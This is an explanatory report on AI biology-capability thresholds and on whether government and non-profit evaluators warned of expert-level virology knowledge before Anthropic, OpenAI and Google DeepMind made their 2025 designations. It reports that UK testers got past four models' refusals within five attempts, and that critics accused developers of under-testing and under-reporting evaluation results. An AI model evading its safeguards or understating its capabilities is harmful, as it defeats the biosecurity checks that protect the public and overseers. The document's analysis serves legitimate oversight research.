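# Outside findings on AI biology capability before developers declared their own thresholds, 2024 to 2025

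## Biology thresholds, outside evaluators and what counts as an earlier warning

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text that includes scientific papers, textbooks and online discussion of laboratory work. As the models improved, they began to answer specialist questions about biology. Researchers find this useful, but people who work to prevent biological attacks worry that an attacker could ask the same questions. From 2023 onwards, the leading developers published safety policies that name this danger. In 2024 and 2025, government institutes and non-profit groups ran their own tests, and some reported that models matched or beat trained biologists on certain laboratory questions. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI began to treat new models as having reached, or possibly reached, the danger levels in their own policies. Whether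 the outside groups warned first depends partly on dates and partly on what their tests measured.

### Why biology has its own thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in a developer's safety policy, at which stronger safeguards are required. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compares capability thresholds with three alternatives. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A limit on the acceptable probability of disaster addresses the danger directly, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably. A developer could also write attack scenarios and judge how much a model would help, but realistic scenarios are hard to build and test. Ability is easier to measure than risk and tracks danger more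 closely than computing power does, and the Forum found that capability thresholds were the most common choice for biology.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, explained its concern with biology in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), where "LLM" means large language model. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, so the worst case is much larger than for weapons with local effects. Cheaper and more standardised laboratory supplies had removed some of the practical barriers for amateurs, so know-how made up more of the remaining difficulty. A chatbot lowers that barrier in a way a website cannot, because it can respond when a person gets stuck. Anthropic classed these risks as low-probability, high-impact scenarios.

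OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible route from the model to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must not have been possible with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves met all of these conditions.

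### The wording in force in 2025

The Forum found that six companies' policies use slight variations of one core threshold. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. Uplift is the usual term for how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone.

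Anthropic calls its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. The Forum's May 2025 comparison gives a fuller wording, which assumes attackers with funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialist expertise at the start. It compares what they could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is strictly the set of protections that CBRN-3 triggers, though in practice people also use the term for the threshold. The protections are defences against persistent attempts at misuse, and security to stop most outsiders from stealing the model's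 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

OpenAI's equivalent threshold is High. A model reaches it in biology if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what unlimited use of 2021 tools would have given. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before it releases the model. A model reaches a higher level, Critical, if it could help experts create highly dangerous new threats, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention.

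Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemini, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The first one for weapons, CBRN Uplift Level 1, is the point at which a model could give a person or group with few resources significant help with scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses, making them substantially more able to cause mass casualties than they would be without generative AI. Google DeepMind also sets an alert below the level. When it introduced its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. A model that sets off the alert is therefore near enough to the level to need closer examination, but may or may not have reached it.

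These definitions differ most in their point of comparison. Anthropic chose 2023 as its baseline year and OpenAI chose 2021, for a reason the Forum explains. If a company compares each new model with the tools already available, every step looks small, and the total increase in ability can go unnoticed. A fixed year avoids that but becomes outdated as the world changes.

None of the three companies puts a number on "significant" or "meaningful". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that it is unclear whether High means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The Forum accepts that developers have to use judgement here, and advises them to base it on several kinds of evidence because no single evaluation is likely to settle the matter. An outside body therefore cannot show with one score that a model has crossed a threshold, and the company makes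 the final decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make that decision at Anthropic. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

That decision, once announced, is a designation, meaning a developer's formal statement that a model has reached a threshold or must be treated as if it had. The second case matters a great deal in 2025 because Anthropic's policy requires the company to show that a model is far enough below the threshold, or else act as though the model had passed it. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic anticipates a substantial period in which a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule the danger out. A designation made on that basis is precautionary, and it can come before anyone, inside the company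 or outside, has shown that the model gives a novice the help the threshold describes. The policy also gives outside findings a formal role, since Anthropic's assessment should take account of external evaluations of its models, or of similar ones, where they exist.

### The designations and the alert of 2025

Anthropic moved first, announcing ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025), eight days after version 2.2 of its policy took effect. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed the protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if further tests put the model below the threshold. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard and covered both models in one system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and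 safety decisions.

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic's and OpenAI's designations were therefore both precautionary.

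On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that works through several lines of reasoning in parallel, had reached the alert for CBRN Uplift Level 1. Deep Think looks like the first Gemini model to do so, since Google DeepMind traced a separate alert, for cyberattacks, back to the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro but named no predecessor for the CBRN alert. The company left open, pending more study, whether Deep Think had reached the level itself. It launched the model with extra safeguards because it could not rule that out, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI had done. One could reasonably count either two or three designations in 2025. The strict count is two, because Google DeepMind's table of results lists "more evaluation needed" instead of a verdict on the level.

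### The outside evaluators

An outside evaluator is a body other than the developer that tests a model. Some of its tests are pre-deployment tests, which it runs before a model's public release with access that the developer grants. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, makes the usual argument for outside evaluators, that a company has an incentive to test or report too little because a bad result brings restrictions on its own product. But it adds that outside evaluators test less often than companies do and may not get the newest models before release.

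The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute in 2024, is a British government body that tests advanced models. According to Ho and Berg, its May 2024 evaluations covered five models from major developers. Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Anthropic has credited both institutes with testing its models before deployment.

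SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics and biological attacks, writes tests for AI models and has its own biologists probe them by hand. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from AI, were the main developers of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The test consists of expert-written troubleshooting questions, which describe a failed or puzzling experiment and ask what went wrong or what to do next. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation best known for its work on defence and security policy, has published several analyses of language models and biological weapons, which together covered more than 30 models by Ho and Berg's count.

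Developers also run outsiders' tests themselves. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, and Google DeepMind tested Gemini on an earlier version of the VCT. These results are weaker evidence of an outside warning than those from a test that SecureBio runs and publishes itself, because the company learns the result first and decides when to share it.

### Knowledge, uplift and risk

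Reports on AI and biology often move from claiming that a model knows more than virologists to claiming that it can help an amateur, and then that an attack has become more likely. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Testers measure a model's knowledge, meaning what it can answer correctly, by comparing its score with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions. The method is inexpensive, and testers can repeat it on every new model. But a test becomes saturated when all models score so high that the results no longer distinguish them. Ho and Berg found that most public biology tests were saturated by June 2025, with the VCT as an exception.

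Uplift is how much a model improves what people can do, so measuring it requires human participants. Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical attacker. One group had basic internet resources, and the other had those plus Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence specialists graded the plans, and neither group entered a laboratory. The group with Claude Opus 4 did much better, but a written plan leaves out tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain from laboratory work and seldom write down. Anthropic had tried a laboratory version in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures, and saw no uplift, but the sample was too small to settle much.

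Risk is the probability and scale of actual harm. It depends on how many people would try, whether they could get materials and facilities, how likely they were to be caught, and how well the released model's safeguards held. Google DeepMind noted that even a well-informed attacker would need restricted materials and specialised skills, and would often fail. Developers test models with refusals switched off or reduced, because a determined attacker might find a way round them, so a designation describes the model without the full safeguards that the public encounters. A model can therefore have enough ability to cross a threshold on the day of its release and still add little risk, if its safeguards work.

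Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define their biology thresholds in terms of uplift, but most of the outside results that drew attention in 2024 and 2025 measured knowledge. Google DeepMind treats the information in its multiple-choice tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. Ho and Berg similarly argue that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, while a high score is ambiguous. When an outside body reports that a model beats specialists, it therefore removes a reason for reassurance. That alone can have consequences under a policy like Anthropic's, where the company must prove that a model is below the threshold.

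### Four dates

A finding about a model has up to four dates: when the evaluator tested a particular version of the model, when the developer was told (usually in private), when the finding was published, and when a designation followed, if one did.

Publication and designation are easy to date, since both leave a dated document. The other two dates often stay hidden unless the evaluator or the company discloses them. For example, eight SecureBio staff members examined ChatGPT agent before launch, and OpenAI summarized their results in the system card of 17 July 2025, which also announced the High designation. The outside finding and the company's decision were therefore published together, although SecureBio made its measurements earlier, by an interval that the system card does not give.

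Whether an outside finding counts as an earlier warning can depend on which dates are compared. In an invented example, a developer called Orrery is preparing a model, Orrery 5, and an independent testing body, the Larch Institute, gets access before release. Both organizations find that the model gives novices substantial help on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

| Event | Larch Institute's finding | Orrery's own finding |
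|---|---|---|
| Measured | 10 March | 1 March |
| Orrery informed | 24 March | 1 March |
| Published | 2 September | 20 May |
| Orrery designates the model | 20 May | 20 May |

Orrery took its measurement nine days before the institute did, but the institute can truthfully say that it warned the company eight weeks before the designation. Orrery also published fifteen weeks before the institute, so a journalist reading the institute's paper in September would take it for a late confirmation of something the company had already admitted. If Orrery had kept its 1 March test secret, the same journalist could have concluded that the institute's private message prompted the designation.

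On 20 November of the previous year, the institute had published a paper showing that an older model, Orrery 4, beat trained biologists on a set of troubleshooting questions. By publication date, that puts the outsiders six months ahead of the designation. But the paper was about a different model, which Orrery had judged to be below its threshold, and it measured knowledge, while the threshold concerns uplift. The paper counts as the earlier warning only if Orrery 4 was already close enough to the threshold for its score to matter. Orrery would answer that its own tests of Orrery 4 had shown too little help to novices, and the dispute would then depend on how good those tests were.

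## Three views on who warned first

Critics of the AI companies say that outsiders found expert-level ability in models that the developers still rated below their thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI say they had warned about biology themselves and used outside tests along the way. A third group, including several biosecurity researchers, doubts that anyone has raised a true alarm, because a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Each view combines arguments that several people made at different times, often about something narrower, and no single author makes the whole case.

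### Outsiders warned first

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott come closest to making the full case for this view. In *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published in AI Frontiers the same week as the VCT paper, they wrote that the risks of publicly available models "were not discovered until now". All the models they listed had outscored more than half of the virologists who took the test, on questions from the virologists' own specialities. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet placed any model at its biology threshold. Hendrycks and Hiscott also thought the companies were setting the bar in the wrong place. If a company worries only when a model does better than today's leading models, it would not worry about one that matched a working virologist, who plainly has the skills to do harm.

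Their argument about timing explains why the order of events matters. To protect a model, a developer has to decide which questions it should refuse, build training data for the refusals, train filters with experts' help and install them across every product. That can take months. A company that begins only when its own tests show danger will have an unprotected model on sale in the meantime. By this reasoning, an outside warning is useful if it arrives well before the designation, even without proof that the model is over the threshold.

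Luca Righetti had made a more careful case in late 2024 in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, which he wrote in a personal capacity while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. The piece examined o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released that September. OpenAI had raised its rating for weapons risk from low to medium but kept the model below High, arguing that making a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that models cannot replace. Righetti asked what evidence could support that claim, and argued that a test can rule a danger out only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice make a threat and the model clearly fails it.

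OpenAI had reported three multiple-choice tests in support, and by Righetti's account none of them met both conditions. One was easy enough to be informative, but o1-preview did about as well on it as experts with internet access, a comparison OpenAI had left out. Another had no expert baseline, so a reader could not tell whether the model's 69% was good or bad. On the third, o1-preview fell well short of specialists, but the questions imitated professional research and had little to do with troubleshooting at the bench. Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of High, and added, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either."

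Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, extended the complaint to 2025's models in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He observed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, matched or beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported and scored near the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why results like these left o3 below its High threshold. Stein-Perlman also accused the companies of under-eliciting, or testing models in ways that don't bring out their full ability, such as by withholding tools or allowing only one attempt.

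His clearest example comes from outside biology. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, scored a Claude model at 0.51 on a set of AI research tasks, and Anthropic later got only 0.24 from that model's successor. Anthropic said the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. The gap makes under-testing in biology plausible but does not demonstrate it. Similarly, the incentive that Ho and Berg described makes under-reporting plausible without showing that it happened.

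The outsiders were also late by their own standard. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low for weapons risk, and the model had been public for eleven months when the VCT paper showed it outscoring more than half of the virologists. Hendrycks and Hiscott accepted that no freely available model could yet make and release a virus for a user with no expertise, but they thought the danger began well short of that point.

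### Developers were not behind

The case that developers warned first comes almost entirely from the developers, who have an obvious interest in it, but much of it rests on dated documents. In 2023, well before any of the outside results from 2024 and 2025, Anthropic published *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, which describes a project in which outside biosecurity experts probed its models. Anthropic concluded that models "might soon present risks to national security, if unmitigated".

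Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, released on 19 March 2025, reported that Claude had gone from below to comfortably above the expert baseline on SecureBio's virology test within a year. SecureBio and its partners published their own paper five weeks later. Anthropic's post described "early warning" signs and placed current models below the company's thresholds, but said they were getting closer to the one that requires ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 two months later. It had also explained why it did not act sooner. In a small trial, novices with Claude planned a hypothetical attack somewhat better than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

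By the time of o3, OpenAI was saying that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, the company said it expected upcoming models to reach High. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach that level. ChatGPT agent followed 29 days later. OpenAI maintained that o3 itself was below High, but it had already put early versions of its safeguards on the model, including monitors that block suspicious biology conversations. This partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott, since the company had begun the slow work of protection before its own policy required it.

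Both companies could also say that outsiders were part of the process all along. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model and, according to NIST, the American institute's parent agency, gave OpenAI their findings before the release. OpenAI said it had consulted external experts "at every stage" of its biology work. Anthropic said it drew on the institutes' analysis when it set the safety level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model it released in February 2025. The companies could therefore argue that they had listened to whatever outside evaluators told them, and that the two sides were not competing to warn first.

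Most of these warnings, though, were about the next model. They gave readers no test for whether the current model already posed the danger, which Righetti and Stein-Perlman were asking for. OpenAI conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. A company will seldom appear to have declared the danger late if it keeps saying the danger is near and alone decides when it has arrived.

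### Neither side raised a true alarm

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), whose authors include Sara Hooker and Sayash Kapoor, reviewed the available research and found it young and often speculative. Studies comparing people using a model with people using the internet had not found a significant increase in risk. The paper describes the stages from harmful intention, through design and laboratory work, to release. A question-and-answer test is relevant to only some of these stages. The version published in conference proceedings in 2025 still interpreted the literature as showing no immediate risk from current models.

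In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera, a writer at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, explains why a high score may mean little. Scientists have published instructions for most of the relevant techniques over several decades, but beginners still fail because biology is learned by apprenticeship, more like plumbing or surgery than like other sciences. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included microbiologists, but its biological attack harmed no one because its members lacked practical judgement about the specific steps involved.

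Olvera fears that "we may be measuring the wrong thing". A test that misses practical skill can raise a false alarm today, and it will fail to detect the skill if models later acquire it. She makes a partial exception for SecureBio's virology test, which aims to measure practical knowledge, though she considers its power to predict real-world ability unproven.

Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if the skills of a few hundred top virologists reach hundreds of millions of people, the chance of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, gives a reason to doubt this: "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon." American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, yet attacks have remained extremely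 rare. David Manheim, who founded a research group on resilience to disasters, says in the same article that the few people who want to carry out attacks seldom have the skills. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, because a tool that supplies the skills would matter most to those few people.

The best evidence for the sceptics came after the designations. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on harmless laboratory tasks, about half of them with mid-2025 models, including o3 and Claude 4. On the main measure, the group with models did no better than the group with only the internet, which surprised many experts. However, the group with models did better at 16 of the 17 intermediate steps, and the estimated effect on the average novice's success ranged from a reduction of about a third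 to more than a doubling. That makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is unclear whether a doubling would have counted as crossing a threshold. Anthropic did set a numerical threshold for its planning trial of Claude Opus 4, which Ho and Berg report as a fivefold uplift over the internet-only baseline, but that trial graded written plans instead of laboratory work.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier "may create a false sense of security", because people can put much more of a technical project into words than sceptics suppose. They concluded from conversations with three 2024 models that models could already guide a motivated user. However, these conversations don't show what a beginner could do with a model's explanations, which is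 the point in dispute.

The forum essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* makes a different objection, that novices are the wrong people to study because help to people with some expertise matters more and will come sooner. If that is right, a trial in which AI gave novices little help is weak evidence about the earliest danger.

### Claims that can stand together

Many of these claims are compatible. Righetti, who in 2024 faulted OpenAI for failing to show that a model was safe, also co-authored the Active Site trial, which did not show that the models were dangerous. These positions are consistent because a company can lack the evidence to rule out a danger that nobody has the evidence to establish. A developer that makes a precautionary designation officially takes nearly the same position. After its own designation, Anthropic accepted that a risk assessment needs more than a model's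 performance "on a quiz". Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who run SecureBio's AI work, agree, and in *SecureBio AI* they call the link between test scores and real-world risk "an open question".

Credit for the virology result is also shared. SecureBio and its partners built the test and recruited the virologists, and Anthropic was early in telling the public that a model had outperformed them. Hendrycks and Hiscott are wrong if they mean that no developer had noticed, but they can fairly say that Anthropic noticed by using an outside test.

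Other claims contradict each other. Hendrycks and Hiscott say publicly available models have raised the risk by orders of magnitude, while *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concludes that they pose no immediate risk. OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below the High threshold is hard to reconcile with Stein-Perlman's reading of the company's own results. These conflicts stem from four disagreements about the order of the dates, whether outside results changed decisions, what a score proves, and how independent the evaluators were.

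### The order of the dates

Anthropic published before the VCT paper came out, but the VCT researchers may have privately notified developers first. Chow reported in TIME in April 2025, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, that the researchers had sent their results to the major companies "months ago". xAI, which makes the Grok models, acknowledged the work in a memo that February, so at least one developer knew of it before Anthropic's post in March.

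Two dates would do most to settle whether SecureBio or Anthropic was first: when the researchers first told the company that a Claude model had beaten the virologists, and when Anthropic first saw this in a test of its own. If the message came first, the outsiders warned first in the fullest sense. Anthropic said that Claude improved on the test over a year, so it may have been running the test on each new model. That would favour the developers, but Anthropic could also have tested the older models later to draw the graph.

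The sceptics think these are the wrong dates and would look instead for the first good measurement of what novices could do in a laboratory. Anthropic's 2024 pilot with eight people is an early candidate, and it did not prompt a warning.

### Whether outside results changed decisions

The strongest claim that the VCT paper influenced a developer comes from the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, which credits the paper with new safeguards at xAI. Chow describes the February memo more cautiously, as a list of safeguards that xAI would "potentially utilize" in later models. He also found that Anthropic had put the results in its system cards without proposing specific measures in response, that OpenAI pointed to new biology safeguards on the models it had released the week before, and that Google declined to comment.

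One comparison is evidence against outside findings having strongly influenced the two companies that made designations. Ho and Berg noted in June 2025 that o3 had the highest score on the virology test. OpenAI left o3 below High, while Anthropic had by then designated Claude Opus 4. The companies have different policies, so the mismatch is not decisive, but a reader who knew only the outside scores would have guessed wrongly which model was designated first. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) lists Anthropic's own planning trials as a factor in the Opus 4 decision. This is consistent with the developers' account, and also with the sceptics' view, since the trials tested people using a model rather than a model answering questions.

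Showing that an outsider changed a company's decision would require the company's provisional verdict from before it received the outside result, and a different verdict afterwards. An outside report that a company lists among its sources could have had any amount of influence, including none. For example, Anthropic used the institutes' findings on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its final verdict was that the model stayed below the threshold, so the findings' influence is unclear. Stein-Perlman would not be surprised if there were no reversals anywhere, since he doubts that even the companies' own test results affect their decisions much.

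### What a score proves

Righetti's criterion for ruling out a danger has a counterpart for ruling one in. A high score would prove danger only if the test were at least as hard as the real task and depended on the same skills. No written test meets that standard, so the sceptics are right that a score alone cannot establish uplift. They have less reason to assume that scores always overstate it.

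Righetti found a case in OpenAI's reports that suggests the opposite. On a written test with long biology questions, novices scored 20 to 30% with the internet and 50 to 70% with GPT-4o, but in a later report GPT-4o scored close to 0% on its own. Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between. If it did not, a person working with a model could do far more than the model's own score suggests.

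To settle the question, researchers would need to measure both test scores and the change in what people achieve in a laboratory, in the same way for several generations of models. If laboratory results rise with scores, even a year or two behind, the early scores were a real warning, and whoever published them first deserves the credit. If scores climb and laboratory results stay flat, the sceptics are right. The Active Site trial provides one data point. Earlier trials add little because, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* notes, some had only eight to ten participants and they typically tested a single model. Trials should also include people with some training. If they gained much more than novices did, the forum essay's objection would hold, and the companies' thresholds, which describe help to beginners, would focus on the wrong group.

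### How independent the evaluators were

The claim that outsiders warned first matters most if they were free to say what companies would not. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers, assesses their models before release, and has supplied data used to design some of those models. It also has grants from the developers' industry body and a contract with the American government's testing centre. These ties can make its findings better informed, and developers can cite them as proof that they sought outside scrutiny, but they also make SecureBio partly a supplier to the developers.

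The contracts, especially any terms that let a developer delay or veto publication, would show how much this matters. So would a direct comparison in which the developer and the evaluator each tested the same model on the same questions. If outsiders regularly got higher scores, as METR did on its research tasks, the results would solidly support the suspicion that companies under-test in biology. If the scores agreed, the developers could say that they had measured honestly, and the argument would move to how they interpreted the numbers.

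Developers' money also supported the evidence the sceptics prefer. Active Site thanks the Frontier Model Forum and the charity Sentinel Bio for support. Anthropic had announced in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Forum, together with Sentinel Bio. That study appears to be the same trial. A finding of little uplift suits companies that sell the models. However, the researchers fixed the criteria for success in advance, and the scientists who judged the work did not know which group a participant belonged to, which limits how far a funder could have shaped the result. If a publicly funded repeat of the trial produced the same result, the sceptics' case would be much harder to dismiss.

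## What government institutes found in 2024 and when they published it

In May 2024, a year before any developer made a designation, the British institute published evidence that some AI models could answer biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. Over the following months it withheld most of its biology results from the public, while the American institute published scores that looked much less worrying for two well-known models. In December 2025 the British institute disclosed when models had first outperformed its experts. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both made designations.

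### The British tests of May 2024

On 20 May 2024, UK AISI published results for five large language models already in public use (*Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, 2024). It identified them only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The tests covered chemistry and biology as well as hacking, unsupervised computer work and the strength of the models' safeguards.

For the science part, UK AISI used more than 600 private questions written by experts. The basic biology questions covered material found in textbooks and on websites. The advanced biology and advanced chemistry questions required knowledge from particular research papers or from laboratory experience. The remaining area, automating biology, concerned handing experiments to laboratory robots or outside facilities. Some questions were written as if by a beginner and contained a misconception that the model had to notice to answer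 well. Others were written as if by a specialist, with narrow subjects and technical vocabulary. The models had to answer in their own words rather than choose from a list.

The human experts had doctorates or relevant work experience. They knew the format in advance, could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, a later account of the institute's methods, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggest that experts with ample time and web access might mark the upper limit of what people can do. So the comparison was demanding, but few experts took part. Two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each question on chemistry and automation. In advanced biology, 11 experts each answered a subset of the questions.

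A small group of experts can also produce a baseline that is too low. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when a question looked too hard, some paid participants typed a brief wrong answer and moved on. If that happens often, the scores understate the experts' ability and make any model that matches them look better than it is. The institute tried to limit the problem by working with people it already knew well.

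Red, Blue and Purple performed about as well as the experts overall. Green was slightly weaker, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Yellow was clearly weaker because it gave partial or incomplete answers more often than the experts did. Purple beat the experts on some topics, such as advanced biology questions that required coming up with ideas, where it combined very specific knowledge with some inventiveness. The models did worse than the experts on other topics, such as writing code for laboratory robots, where they sometimes made up commands.

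Another AI model marked the answers, and this marking was the weakest part of the study. UK AISI had adjusted the grader until it agreed better with human experts, and it rarely marked an answer correct when the experts had marked it incorrect (less than 1% of the time). It did much worse at deciding what counted as partly correct. The institute measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two markers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.52 between the grader and the humans, and 0.8 between the humans themselves. If chance alone would make two markers agree on 40% of answers, for example, these values correspond to agreement on about 71% and 88% of answers.

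The grader rarely passed a wrong answer as right, so lenient marking of bad answers is unlikely to explain the models' expert-level performance. But Yellow fell short mainly on partial answers, which the grader handled least reliably, so its gap with the experts, the largest of any model's, is also among the least certain. UK AISI said it had improved the grader after the tests. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen later reported agreement of 0.75 to 0.90 on finished question sets, but they used a different statistic, suited to grades ordered from wrong to right, so the figures do not show how much the grader had improved.

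The institute gave each developer detailed findings on its own model, so the companies knew more than the public did. Each had learned its result by the time of publication. The institute did not compare any model with a developer's capability threshold, and it warned that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". It said that its science questions tested knowledge retrieval and that it was already studying how much models improve what people can do.

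In the same exercise, UK AISI tried simple methods of getting round the refusals of four of the models. Within five attempts, each model complied at least once with almost every harmful request. The institute also tried these methods on harmless questions about similar subjects and saw no substantial drop in accuracy. A reader could therefore learn in May 2024 that several public models had expert-level knowledge of biology and that their safeguards would not keep a determined user from it. Anthropic made its first designation a year and two days after the institute published these results.

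The May post is therefore the clearest early public warning from a government, but it did not name the models. Readers so could not check whether a developer had rated the same model as low risk, or ask that developer to explain the difference.

### The joint tests of two named models

The next government results did name the models. US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December, 13 days after o1's. Each is a short summary of a longer technical report. Both developers had the institutes' findings by the time they released their models.

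The two institutes ran separate tests, and all the published biology results come from US AISI. It used LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical biological research. The benchmark's creators had already tested human experts on the questions, so US AISI could compare model scores with theirs. US AISI and UK AISI explained the choice by noting that models had caught up with experts on tests of textbook knowledge, so a slightly higher score on such a test would mean little.

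US AISI used 1,166 questions from five of the benchmark's eight question sets. It considered the sets on sequences, cloning and protocols the most relevant to biological risk. The technical reports show the scores in bar charts and describe in words how each model compared with the experts.

| Question set | Questions | What it tests | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA (with software tools) | 600 | Interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better than experts | Weaker, though close |
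| CloningScenarios (with software tools) | 33 | Reasoning through multi-step DNA cloning problems | Significantly weaker | Weaker on single answers, about equal on a majority vote |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Understanding and troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| FigQA | 181 | Reading figures in research papers | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| TableQA | 244 | Reading tables in research papers | Similar | Similar |

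The people who set the human scores for the sequence and cloning questions had been able to use specialist software, so US AISI gave the models a comparable tool, a Python interpreter in which they could write and run short programs using standard packages for DNA and protein sequences. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored significantly below the experts on every set except the one about tables. With it, Claude scored slightly above them on the 600 sequence questions, but its cloning score did not clearly change. US AISI concluded that where tools help, tests with tools give the more accurate picture, because real users can often get the same software.

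US AISI also adjusted the human baseline. Experts could decline a question for lack of information, but models had to answer every question and would sometimes guess correctly. US AISI therefore gave the experts the score a random guess would have earned on each question they declined. For example, an expert who got 64 of 100 questions right and declined 20, each with four options, would have a raw score of 64% and an adjusted score of 69%, because random guesses would get five of the 20 right on average. The adjustment is fair, but it raises the score a model needs to match the experts.

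The cloning set is too small to distinguish between similar scores. The reports' error bars show one standard error, which for a model scoring around 50% is about nine percentage points on the 33 cloning questions and about two on the 600 sequence questions. A modest gap between a model and the experts could therefore mean very little on the cloning questions, though the same gap could be real on the sequence questions.

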